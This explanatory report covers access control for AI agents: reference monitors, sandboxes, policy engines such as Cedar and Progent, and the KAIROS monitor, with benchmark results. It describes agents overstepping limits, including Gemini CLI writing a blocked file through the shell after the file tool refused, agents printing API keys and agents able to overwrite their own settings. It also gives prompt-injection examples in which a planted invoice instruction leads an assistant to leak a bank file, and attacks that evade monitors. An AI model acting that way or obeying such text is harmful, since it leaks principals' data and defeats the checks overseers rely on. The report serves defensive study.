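# Access control for AI agents: reference monitors, no-sharing defaults and controlled data egress

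## What an agent can reach, and what a reference monitor does

Access control for AI agents determines what an agent may read, change, run and send. An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, together with the software that runs it. It works for a principal, the person or organisation that set the task, and usually acts with the principal's own authority, using the same files, logins and mailbox. Text that the agent reads while working can steer it, so a stranger who wrote some of that text can use the principal's authority through the agent.

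Researchers worked out most of the main ideas for limiting the damage in the early 1970s, for computers shared by people with different access rights. The best known is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every access against a policy, resists tampering and is small enough to verify. Agent designers combine it with a no-sharing default, under which no data passes between agents, users or sessions unless a policy expressly permits it. They also try to control egress, the data that leaves the controlled environment, often by forcing all of it through a single guarded exit.

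### The agent loop and its reach

An agent works in a repeated cycle of model output, tool call and result. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the software around the model, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run an operation such as reading a file or sending an email. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the operation, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model produces a message without a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

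The model never accesses files directly. It outputs text and other software acts on that text, so a check could always be placed between the two. But every result, whoever wrote it, is added to the text the model uses to produce its next request.

Agents can do most of what a computer can do. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that current coding agents read and write files, run shell commands, start sub-agents, fetch web pages, call remote services and load third-party extensions. Agents can also reach credentials, often ones that nobody gave them. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that with all three, a process could read secrets such as API keys from another process of the same user. When they asked directly for such a secret, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs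 and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's agent masked it every time, but the model did this in its output and no mechanism enforced it.

Memory extends this reach over time. Many agents keep notes that later sessions load. In all three coding agents, a note the agent wrote in one session reappeared in the model's input in the next. A false fact or an instruction can therefore enter memory once and take effect weeks later, in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with, as a security researcher explains in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*. So far, mostly researchers have demonstrated such attacks.

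By default, everything an agent runs has the full authority of the user who started the agent. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in agents. Eleven carried over with essentially the same meaning, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. These counts depend on judgement, since 84 of the verdicts are based on documentation and argument alone. Still, experiments on 25 of the mechanisms changed only two verdicts, both from "missing" to something like "present but easy to get around".

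### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its principal. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C (2025) for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it, and the model treats the line as an instruction.

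The title compares prompt injection with a much older attack on databases, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers fixed the older problem by sending commands and data separately, so that data cannot run as a command. David C argues that no such fix exists for a language model, which receives a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. Training a model to prioritize instructions, or marking untrusted passages, makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't create a boundary between instructions and data. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

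Suppose the owner of a small firm asks an assistant to match each invoice in a folder to a payment and email a summary to the accountant. To do this, the assistant also needs the bank file, which lists the firm's accounts and transactions. One invoice comes from an attacker and contains, below the line items, an instruction to send the bank file to an outside address.

With no monitor in place, the harness reads the invoices, including the attacker's, and appends their text to the prompt. It also reads the bank file, as the task requires. If the model follows the planted instruction, it outputs a tool call that sends an email with the bank file attached. The harness runs the call because it is well formed, the owner's account can open the file and the mailbox login is valid. The assistant then finishes the reconciliation and sends the accountant a correct summary, so the owner sees nothing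 wrong. The attack requires no stolen password or software bug, and no one can recall the bank file once it has been sent.

An injection like this does not always work. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) measured an attack success rate of 47.0% against undefended agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the material an agent reads during routine tasks. The rate depends on the models and attacks tested, and an attacker who can retry is more likely to succeed than one with a single attempt. The sender may be a well-known company rather than an obvious criminal. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought local data and operating instructions, which had been part of its anti-abuse measures, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

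OpenAI has said that prompt injection against AI browsers is probably here to stay (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). David C concludes that designers should focus on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. Many designers go further and treat the agent as hostile. Hempel and colleagues assume that it may attempt any operation and may try to mislead the monitor about its purpose. *Agenra* (2026) presents a language for writing authorisation rules, with the goal of blocking forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. Assuming hostility is useful even though agents mostly do as their users wish, because a limit that holds against a hostile agent also holds against a confused one, and designers don't have to determine which they have.

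### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

Designers usually describe what an agent may do in terms of subjects, objects and operations. A subject is whatever acts, such as a user or a program. An object is whatever it acts on, such as a file, a device or another program. An operation is what the subject does to the object. In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) arranged these in an access matrix, with a row for each subject (Lampson's word was "domain"), a column for each object and a set of permitted operations in each cell. A request by subject s to perform operation r on object o passes only if r belongs to A[s, o], the cell in row s and column o.

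For the invoice task, a sensible matrix might look like this:

| | Invoice folder | Bank file | Mail to the accountant | Mail to other addresses | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | read, write | read, write | send | send | run |
| Assistant | read | read | send | | |

Default deny refuses whatever no policy expressly permits, so an empty cell blocks the email to the attacker. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, credit the principle to E. Glaser in 1965 and argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. A forgotten permission stops legitimate work and prompts a user to complain, while a forgotten prohibition disrupts nothing and can go unnoticed for years.

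The assistant's row is short because of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the authority its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it because a narrow grant limits the harm from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to investigate when someone has misused a privilege. The assistant doesn't need to run shell commands to match invoices to payments, so it has no shell access.

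On an ordinary laptop, though, the assistant has no row of its own. It runs as the owner, so the operating system treats its requests as the owner's. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning authority a program can use merely because it runs as a certain user, without anyone granting it for the task. In the undefended run, the assistant's row was in effect a copy of the owner's, with "send" under every address. Enforcing the shorter row first requires a mechanism that distinguishes the assistant's requests from the owner's.

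### Anderson's three requirements

Some part of the system has to consult the matrix. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) took up that problem for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel behind the study worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs. Designers had built the controls in existing systems to contain accidents. Every known attempt by a "tiger team", a group hired to break in, had succeeded. Anderson added that a failed attempt would have proved little, since the remaining flaws would still be unknown. An agent that has read a hostile invoice is in much the same position as that user, because it already has access to the system and can run programs.

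Anderson proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised types of reference. The study set three requirements for any mechanism that implements it.

The mechanism must be tamper-proof, meaning that the program being checked cannot alter the check. A prompt instruction to stay inside the invoice folder fails, as Li and colleagues argue, because it reaches the model in the same stream as the invoice that contradicts it. A settings file that the agent can write to is also suspect. In their most permissive mode, all three coding agents could overwrite their own settings, although the experiment did not establish that the changes took effect.

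A reference monitor must always be invoked, a requirement that Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation. Anderson's example of a system that failed to meet it was GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but the program needed the operating system to read or write any device, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended. Agents have had the same flaw in their tools. When Li and colleagues had Gemini CLI write a file outside its permitted folder, the file tool blocked the write, but the shell tool had no such check. The agent wrote the file through the shell in all five runs with a live model, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. Codex CLI had a related gap in January 2026. Bolin notes that its sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, covered only the built-in shell tool,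 and that tools from outside servers had to enforce their own limits.

The monitor must also be small enough to analyse and test completely. Treating the entire GCOS III operating system as the monitor would have failed this requirement, because the monitor would then have had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The requirement also counts against using a language model as the monitor, since nobody can yet verify what one will do on every input, however well it seems to behave.

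Anderson observed that if the check is suspended for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves. That apparatus is now called the trusted computing base, the parts of a system whose failure would break its security. Every exemption from checking makes it larger and harder to verify. Hempel and colleagues' trusted computing base consists of the monitor, the host machine and the isolation layer around the agent. The agent and its model are outside it, so the security argument does not depend on their behaviour.

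Whether a product meets the three requirements can depend on what else its user installs. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy between the model and its tools that is designed to meet all three: every tool call passes through the proxy, the proxy runs in a separate process that the agent cannot modify, and its rules are deterministic and can be tested layer by layer. This holds as long as the proxy is the only path to the tools. Many coding agents come with a direct shell and a built-in web tool, and *Epistemic Guard* (2026), which presents a similar proxy, states that mediation is complete only if the agent has neither.

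Even a flawless monitor cannot enforce a rule that someone forgot to write, as *Agenra* acknowledges. Anderson also left several things to other defences, including proof of each user's identity, the physical safety of the machine and the protection of its communication lines.

### The confinement problem

A monitor that enforces the access matrix perfectly can still allow the bank file to leak. Suppose the owner also wants the assistant to write to suppliers about invoices that do not match, so the assistant's row gains "send" for the suppliers' addresses, and the attacker is one of those suppliers. If the assistant follows the planted instruction, it reads the bank file and sends it to the attacker. The monitor allows both requests because the assistant has permission for each, and the matrix has no cell for sending a particular file to a particular address.

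Lampson named this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer gives data to a service, meaning a program that someone else wrote. The customer can prevent the service from touching anything else, but it may still pass that data to the service's owner. Lampson noticed that a service that does its job badly leaves wrong outputs as evidence, while one that leaks usually leaves no sign. The owner in the invoice example sees a correct summary and so has no sign of the leak. With agents, the party who profits from the leak need not have written the program, only one of the documents it reads.

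Lampson noted that a service might leak data by saving it in a file that the service's owner can read, sending it in a message, or encoding it in the bill. It might also use a covert channel, a means of passing information through something not intended to carry it, such as the load on the machine. Total isolation, Lampson's rule that a confined program may call no other program, would stop all of these leaks. Lampson called it "quite impractical", since even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. An assistant under total isolation could not email the accountant. The workable version lets a confined program call others if each is either trusted or also confined. Confinement then depends on the trusted programs, above all the operating system.

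Controlling access to data therefore differs from controlling where the data goes afterwards, which Saltzer and Schroeder described as "putting strings on information". For example, a taxpayer may want a tax adviser to have their income figures but not pass them to a firm that compiles mailing lists, so refusing the adviser access would not help. In 1975 the few computer systems that attempted such control did it incompletely, usually by attaching a label that travelled with the data. The problem remains hard with agents. Hempel and colleagues concede that a monitor outside the agent cannot trace a value that the agent deliberately re-encodes, so their protection against unauthorised release depends on the assumption that the agent will not do this.

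### Where designers disagree

Most designers of agent security would accept Anderson's requirements, but they apply them in different places. Hempel and colleagues check operations at the boundary of the machine in which the agent runs, where tool calls and scripts written by the agent both appear as the same file and network operations. They object that checks on tool calls cover only the actions an agent declares. *Agenra* and *Causality Laundering* instead check tool calls, where the monitor still has access to the operation the agent requested and its arguments.

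There is also disagreement about whether the monitor should check only the requested operation or also the history of the data in it. No policy covers every case. If the assistant tries to write to a supplier whose address appears in no rule, a strict monitor refuses, even when the request is legitimate. The alternative is to refer the case to a person or to a second language model, but that model may read the same invoice and be misled by it too.

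## The view that the monitor belongs at the edge of the machine

An agent can usually do the same thing in several ways. To send a file, it can call an email tool, run a shell command, or write and run a short script. A check on tool calls works well for the email tool, because the call names the operation and its arguments. But a shell command gives the check only a line of text to interpret, and a script may give it only a request to run the script. All three methods produce the same file and network operations at the operating system, which every ordinary program must go through to open a file or contact another machine. A monitor placed there works without knowing which method the agent used.

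NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, written by the company's in-house attack team, argues for placing the monitor at the edge of the machine. An application can inspect a command before it starts, but if the command launches another program, the application cannot monitor or control that program. Attackers often exploit this by reaching a restricted tool through an approved one. Limits set by the operating system cover every process in the sandbox, however it started. OpenAI explains that in Codex, every process descended from a command inherits that command's reduced permissions.

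Placing the monitor at the edge of the machine also requires nothing from the agent's maker. Hempel and colleagues point out that defences built into an agent's framework need a modified harness. Such defences can't be used with closed-source agents, and someone has to re-establish the guarantee after every update.

### Confinement in KAIROS

KAIROS, the monitor that Hempel and colleagues built, runs an unmodified coding agent inside a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent has three channels to the outside: the files in the principal's working directory, the network, and a terminal through which the task arrives and the answer returns. The monitor runs on the host machine and records everything that crosses these channels as an event:

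e = (ch, dir, op, obj, v)

Here ch is the channel, dir is the direction (in or out), op is the operation, obj is the file path, network destination or person at the other end, and v is the content. When the assistant reads an invoice, the event consists of the file channel, the inward direction, a read, and the invoice's path and text. No field records which tool or script caused the event. The agent's trace is the sequence of these events. An outgoing event counts as an effect if releasing it would make it observable outside, as with a file write, a deletion or a network request.

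The design gives three guarantees:

- Every effect that leaves the environment passes the monitor.
- No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
- An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

Hempel and colleagues call this confinement. It holds however hostile the agent is, if the three channels are the only ones and the host and monitor work correctly. It also requires that the company serving the model doesn't collude with the attacker, because the agent sends what it reads to that company's servers. KAIROS decrypts and logs this traffic but always lets it through. Running the model inside the virtual machine would make that last assumption unnecessary.

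Confinement doesn't determine which effects the monitor should release. A monitor that released every effect would satisfy all three guarantees and still leak the bank file.

### What a monitor can enforce

Most sandboxes either allow an operation or block it. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider established the limits of monitors like these, which check a program step by step and halt it when the next step would violate the policy. Such a monitor has information only about the current run, so it can enforce only policies that each run satisfies or violates by itself. It also cannot predict later steps, and the program might stop at any moment, so it must halt a run that violates the policy now, even if later steps would have corrected the violation.

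The policies that remain are called safety properties. Each forbids some bad event, and nothing that happens afterwards can undo the violation. Schneider proved that a monitor that can only allow an action or halt the program can enforce only safety properties. A monitor that can also notify the program of a refusal and let it continue cannot enforce any additional policies.

The access matrix is a safety property because the bad event is an operation with no matching cell. A rule that a program may send nothing after it has read a file is also a safety property. Schneider's monitor for this rule starts in the state "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program first reads a file. If the program then tries to send anything, the monitor halts it. For the invoice assistant, this rule would block the leak, but it would also block the summary to the accountant.

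The owner wants a narrower policy that only keeps information in the bank file from reaching strangers. Schneider showed that no monitor of this kind can enforce such a policy exactly. Whether information flows from one value to another depends partly on what the second value would have been in other possible runs, and the monitor observes only one run. It can enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, but that rule also blocks some legitimate work.

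Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can also suppress an action while reporting to the program that it succeeded, and carry it out later. Such a monitor can hold a doubtful sequence of actions until it is complete and release it only if it is legal, much as a database handles a transaction. They proved that these monitors can enforce strictly more than safety properties. For example, they can enforce a rule that a program which does anything must eventually write an audit record. The monitor holds the program's actions until the program writes the record, then releases them all. A monitor that could only halt the program would have to stop it at its first step, because the record would not exist yet.

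The proof assumes that the monitor can always determine whether a finished sequence is legal. Holding actions back also fails when an action needs a real answer from outside. If the monitor holds back an email, no reply arrives, so the monitor cannot observe what the program would do with one. The monitor also still checks one run at a time, so it cannot control information flow exactly.

### Releasing, refusing and deferring

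KAIROS applies this idea to agents. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an attacker's setup guide leads a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone commits code. Many legitimate projects install hooks, so refusing the write would break ordinary work. Allowing it would leave the hook in place even if its purpose was later discovered. KAIROS therefore defers the decision. The agent continues working, and when it makes a commit, the hook runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send out a private key. The policy refuses that request, and the monitor discards the hook based on this evidence.

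KAIROS holds different types of effects in different ways. It stages file changes by writing them to a separate layer on top of the working directory, so the agent works with the changed files while the principal's copies stay unchanged. It stalls requests that would change something elsewhere, such as a request to post a message, and gives the agent a stand-in reply. It cannot stall a request that fetches a web page, because the agent needs the content, so it has to decide whether to allow the request before it goes out.

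Later steps may build on a staged file or a stand-in reply, so KAIROS groups them with the effect they followed and resolves the group as a whole. The prototype can keep only one group open at a time, so another state-changing request forces KAIROS to resolve the open one. KAIROS also cannot rewind the agent, whose context may still contain a reply about something that never happened, so it tells the agent what it withheld and that the rest of the task still applies.

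The policy is a short file that lists trusted sources, sensitive data and the destinations cleared to receive that data. For each effect, the monitor works through three questions:

1. Does an explicit rule forbid the effect? If so, the monitor refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer the effect, such as the recipient or the command to run, come from a trusted source? The monitor keeps a record of values from trusted sources and looks for a match, ignoring capitals and spaces. The rest of the content need not match, since a summary of an email properly contains text from the email.
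3. Is the data cleared for its destination? The monitor searches the outgoing content for anything it has recorded from sensitive sources.

If no rule forbids the effect and it passes the other two checks, the monitor releases it. Everything else goes to a decision oracle, which can be a person, another policy engine or a language model. The oracle receives the task, the policy, the trace, the origin of each value and the untrusted content behind the effect. Since that content may include the injection, Hempel and colleagues let the oracle rule only on deferred effects and never overturn a refusal. If a model serving as the oracle fails or gives an unreadable answer, the monitor refuses the effect.

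Suppose the owner of the small firm declares the task trusted, the bank file sensitive and the accountant's address cleared to receive it. The assistant reads the invoices and the bank file, follows the planted instruction and tries to email the bank file to the attacker. A script that tried to send the same email would produce the same event. No rule forbids the request, but the address came from an invoice and isn't cleared for bank data, so the monitor stalls the request. The assistant receives a reply saying that the email was sent.

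When the assistant then tries to email the accountant, the monitor must first resolve the stalled request. The oracle decides using the task, which mentions only the accountant, and a note that the other address came from an invoice. If the oracle refuses the request, the bank file is never sent. The monitor lets the summary through without consulting the oracle, because the owner's policy explicitly allows the accountant's address.

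KAIROS also covers the case in which the access matrix failed, where the assistant may write to suppliers and the attacker is one of them. The supplier's address passes on the second question, but the bank data fails on the third, so the request still goes to the oracle.

### How well it works

Hempel and colleagues tested KAIROS on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated groups of applications and 629 cases that pair a task with an injection. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, served as both agent and oracle. The researchers compared KAIROS with defences that change the prompt, a classifier that detects injected text, and two systems that restrict tool calls, Progent and CaMeL. Progent uses a language model to derive rules from the task, while CaMeL turns the task into a program before the agent reads anything untrusted.

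| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Tasks completed without attack (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 82.7 | 59.8 |
| Repeating the task after untrusted text | 44.6 | 87.6 | 63.7 |
| Marking untrusted text as data | 49.2 | 81.7 | 54.2 |
| Injection detector | 9.5 | 40.1 | 24.0 |
| Progent | 11.5 | 78.2 | 57.6 |
| CaMeL | 0.2 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| KAIROS | 2.7 | 85.1 | 69.5 |
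| KAIROS, strict | no measurable change from KAIROS | 42.7 | 34.7 |

KAIROS cut attack success to 2.7%. With no attack present, the agent completed 85.1% of legitimate tasks with KAIROS (its benign utility) and 82.7% without it. With one run per configuration, that gap is too small to count as an improvement. The gain in task completion is larger under attack, plausibly because an undefended agent that follows an injection often drops the user's task, whereas KAIROS tells the agent to continue with it.

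In the strict setting, the monitor refused everything it would otherwise have deferred. Attack success stayed within the variation of a single run, but benign utility halved to 42.7%. On this benchmark, the fixed policy provided the security, while deferral to the oracle restored the lost utility. In runs without attacks, the policy alone released 83% of effects, and the oracle decided the rest, wrongly refusing one.

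Hempel and colleagues rank the defences by benign utility multiplied by the share of attacks that fail, and KAIROS scores highest, at 82.8. Someone guarding a bank file might rank them differently, since CaMeL let through far fewer attacks and a leak can do much more harm than an unfinished task. No attack on KAIROS succeeded in the banking and office-work groups, but 7.9% did in the travel group.

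The results were weaker on harder benchmarks such as AgentDyn, which has 60 open-ended tasks where the agent discovers what to do as it goes. KAIROS reduced attack success there from 37.8% to 1.7%, and benign utility was 51.7%, close to the undefended 53.3%. But under attack the agent completed only 37.1% of tasks, compared with 55.5% undefended. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%, so long tasks would lose the most utility.

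AutoDojo's adaptive attacker is a language model that rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. Attack success was 8.8% with KAIROS, compared with 52.4% with no defence and 7.7% with Progent. The attacks that still worked exploited tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, because the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's. This attacker learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, so one that knew the design could do better.

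The monitor itself added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request, far less time than a model takes to produce its next step. Calls to the oracle increased the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) by 17.7% in runs without attacks and by 33.6% in runs under attack.

None of the three benchmarks has a real machine boundary. Their tools are simulated, so Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to turn each tool call into an event. The policy specified, for every tool, whether its action was reversible and which argument contained the destination. At a real boundary, the monitor would receive file operations and network requests without tool or argument names. The timings come from the real isolation layer, but the attack and utility figures come from an easier setting than the one KAIROS is designed for.

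### What KAIROS excludes

The guarantees do not cover an agent that breaks out of the virtual machine, covert channels, or attacks that only stop the agent from working. They also do not cover harm done by the agent's answer alone. If the invoice leads the assistant to tell the owner that a false bill is genuine, only the reply needs to cross the boundary.

The monitor decides what to release by matching text, so it misses re-encoded data and treats an attacker's value as trusted if an identical value appears in a trusted source. Hempel and colleagues considered marking everything the agent sends as tainted by everything it has read. This would catch re-encoded data, but the monitor would then defer nearly every effect after the agent read its first untrusted document.

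### The sandboxes in Codex and Claude Code

Commercial coding agents use simpler monitors, which allow or block without holding anything. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* (2026) describes one that restricts commands on the user's own computer. OpenAI chose this over a virtual machine because developers' laptops are often heavily customised, and reproducing such a setup elsewhere takes work. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* documents a similar sandbox for Claude Code. Their default settings for commands are:

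| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox active | from the start | only after the user turns it on |
| Writing | the workspace, except directories such as those holding Git and Codex settings | the working directory, a temporary directory and any the user has added, except protected paths |
| Reading | almost anything the user can read | most of the machine, including files that hold login keys |
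| Network | off | through a proxy that checks a list of allowed domains, empty at first |

Both products restrict writing far more than reading. OpenAI explains that compilers and other build tools depend on libraries and settings outside the project, so confining reads to the workspace would break many ordinary jobs. It acknowledges that files containing API keys may remain readable as a result. NVIDIA similarly treats limits on network access, on writes outside the workspace and on changes to configuration files as mandatory, and limits on reading as recommended.

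When sandboxed commands have broad read access, the network restriction has to protect the secrets. In the invoice example, a command could read the bank file but couldn't email it to anyone while the network was off. If the owner opened a route to the mail server to send the summary, the email the attacker wanted sent could use the same route.

An agent can also cause harm without network access. OpenAI notes that it could alter a package installed in the workspace, and the user's editor might later run that package outside the sandbox.

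Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, so a sandbox setting that stops commands from reading a file does not stop the file-reading tool. Hooks run with the user's full access, and so do local MCP servers, which are programs that supply extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. Some shell commands, including any the user has exempted, can also run outside the sandbox, and the agent can ask to rerun a command without it. If the invoice assistant sent its email through a local MCP server, the sandbox would have no effect on the attack.

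A separate environment makes it practical to narrow an agent's read access, because the environment starts without the user's files. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes from the company Prime Radiant that run commands from the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a Linux sandbox. Those commands can reach only the folders and network hosts that the user has allowed. However, users have to make whatever a build needs available inside the sandbox, which is the work OpenAI wanted to spare its users.

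### When the sandbox does not start

A monitor at the edge of the machine gives no protection if the agent runs without it. GitLab, a platform for hosting and building software, offers agents that run automated jobs called flows on its customers' build machines. It runs flows inside the same open-source sandbox software that Claude Code uses, but only if that software is installed, the machine is suitable and the job has permission to create isolated environments. If any of these conditions fails, the flow by default still runs, but without the sandbox and its network rules.

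GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* shows the warning a user would see in the job's log when a command runs directly, without the sandbox. The flow can then finish its work normally. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this failure, in which a missing prohibition disrupts nothing and so goes unnoticed. Running the command directly also breaks Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked, even if the sandbox software has no flaw.

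GitLab version 19.6 added a setting that makes a flow fail if its sandbox cannot start. An administrator can impose it on a whole group of projects, and no single project can override it. But the check looks for the sandbox program inside the job, and a project that uses its own system image or setup script supplies that program itself. GitLab says it cannot guarantee complete isolation in those cases. A check made from outside the job, as in KAIROS, would not depend on what the project had installed.

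### Bytes without purposes

The main objection to this placement is that file and network operations reveal little about what the agent is trying to do. Schneider made a similar point about operating systems, calling their files and processes a "coarse basis" for deciding the minimum access a program needs. If the invoice assistant uses a web-based mail service, its emails to the accountant and to the attacker are both requests to the same server. The recipient's address is somewhere inside the request, in a format the mail service chose, whereas an email tool would have a field for it.

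Hempel and colleagues call this the semantic gap. A policy written for tools can refer to an operation and the role of each argument, whereas their policy can refer only to a path or destination and the values an effect carries. Whatever the policy cannot express goes to the oracle, which must infer the purpose from the task and the trace. The wider the gap, the more security depends on a model that an attacker may be able to manipulate. How much more is unknown, because the adapter in their tests supplied the tool names and arguments that a real boundary lacks.

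Schneider's rule against sending after reading also shows why designers accept the gap. The rule works only if the monitor recognises every way of sending a message, and Schneider warned that some may be buried deep inside the system. At the edge of a virtual machine with three channels, there are few enough ways for an engineer to check. Every extension the user installs can add more among an agent's tools, and a shell makes them practically endless. Hempel and colleagues therefore regard checks on tool calls, which add the meaning missing at the boundary, as a complement to their monitor.

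## The view that every tool call should meet a written policy

When an agent sends an email through a tool, the call contains the operation's name and a separate field for each argument, such as the recipient, the text and any attachments. A monitor between the model and its tools can apply a rule like "send email only to the accountant" to the recipient field. A monitor at the edge of the machine might have to extract the recipient from a web request whose format the mail service chose.

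AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, sells a monitor of this type. Its *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends a single checkpoint outside both the agent and the tools, and argues against three alternatives. Restricting the agent to a fixed workflow gives up the flexibility developers wanted from an agent. People tire of approving if they are asked to approve every step. Putting checks inside each tool scatters the rules across many programs and makes them hard to audit.

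In September 2026, Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published guidance that takes the same position. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they call default deny at tool invocation the most critical architectural pattern for agent security, and write that "the model is never the control". This ranking rests on the judgement of practitioners, one of whom works for a company that sells such monitors, rather than on an experiment. They also recommend other defences, including human approval for high-impact actions and backups that the agent's credentials cannot reach.

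### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine is a program that takes a description of a request and returns "allow" or "deny". Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed, describes a request by its principal (here, the user behind it), its action (the tool), its resource (what the tool acts on) and its context, which includes the tool's arguments. Each rule permits or forbids the requests that meet its conditions. The engine combines the rules as follows:

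1. If any forbid rule matches, it denies the request.
2. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, it allows the request.
3. If no rule matches, it denies the request.

The order of the rules makes no difference, and the same request always gets the same answer.

The owner of the small firm could write this policy for the invoice assistant:

- Permit reading the invoice folder and the bank file.
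- Permit sending an email if the accountant is the only recipient.
- Forbid sending any email with an attachment.

Suppose the assistant calls the email tool to send the summary to the accountant, with no attachment. The second rule permits the call and the third does not apply, so the engine allows it. The assistant then follows the planted instruction and calls the same tool to send an email to the attacker's address with the bank file attached. The third rule forbids this call. Even without that rule, the engine would deny it, because no rule permits email to that address.

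The forbid rule becomes useful when the owner loosens the policy. If the owner permits email to suppliers and the attacker is a supplier, the engine still blocks the attachment. But if the assistant pastes the bank file's contents into the email's text, the engine allows the email.

A rule is only as reliable as the fields it uses. In AWS's example of a shop that gives bulk discounts, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's own tool call. The policy can limit the quantity but not verify that the customer ordered that many.

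Cedar has no loops or stored state, so software can translate a policy into a logical formula and prove things about it before anyone uses it. This can reveal a refund rule that permits nothing because it requires a customer to be both gold and platinum. The software can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose the shop refuses bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and someone then limits that refusal to orders of more than 200 units. The added condition makes the policy more permissive, because an order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount. AWS's analysis reports this, but a person still has to decide whether the shop wanted the change.

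### Progent and policies for each task

A policy that suits every task an assistant might do is too loose for any one of them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate policy for each task, which a language model writes from the user's request. Each policy consists of rules on tool names and arguments. As in Cedar, forbid rules take priority and the monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent receives an explanation of each refusal, so it can continue with the task.

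For some tasks, it becomes clear what is required only after the agent has started. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs more tools. One of those recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also require another tool.

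Progent handles both requests with one test. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. When the model proposes a new policy P′, a solver, which is a program that decides logical formulas, checks whether

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent adopts a new policy automatically if it allows nothing that the old one refused. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, even if an injection misleads the model that writes the policy. The approver still has to distinguish a legitimate expansion from a hostile one, and both can come from text in an email.

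Shi and colleagues report that 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of planted injections, the rates were 70.3% and 3.9%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, served as both the agent and the policy writer, so the undefended rates are now mainly of historical interest. The approver in these tests accepted every expansion of permissions, as a careless user might, so the 1.0% depends on how well the model wrote policies, and the guarantee about shrinking permissions contributed nothing to it. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to consider.

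Later tests by other researchers, including Hempel and colleagues, found a smaller but still large effect. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found that Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. An attack they wrote by hand to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They call this one small data point because they tried a single attack template on a weak model.

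Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *AutoDojo*, using the same adaptive attacker as Hempel and colleagues. Of the five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, only Progent also held against the rewritten attacks. Across the defences tested, attacks succeeded far more often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, without naming an action. Alice's to-do list is a task of this type. A policy can't be narrow if the request doesn't specify what the agent should do.

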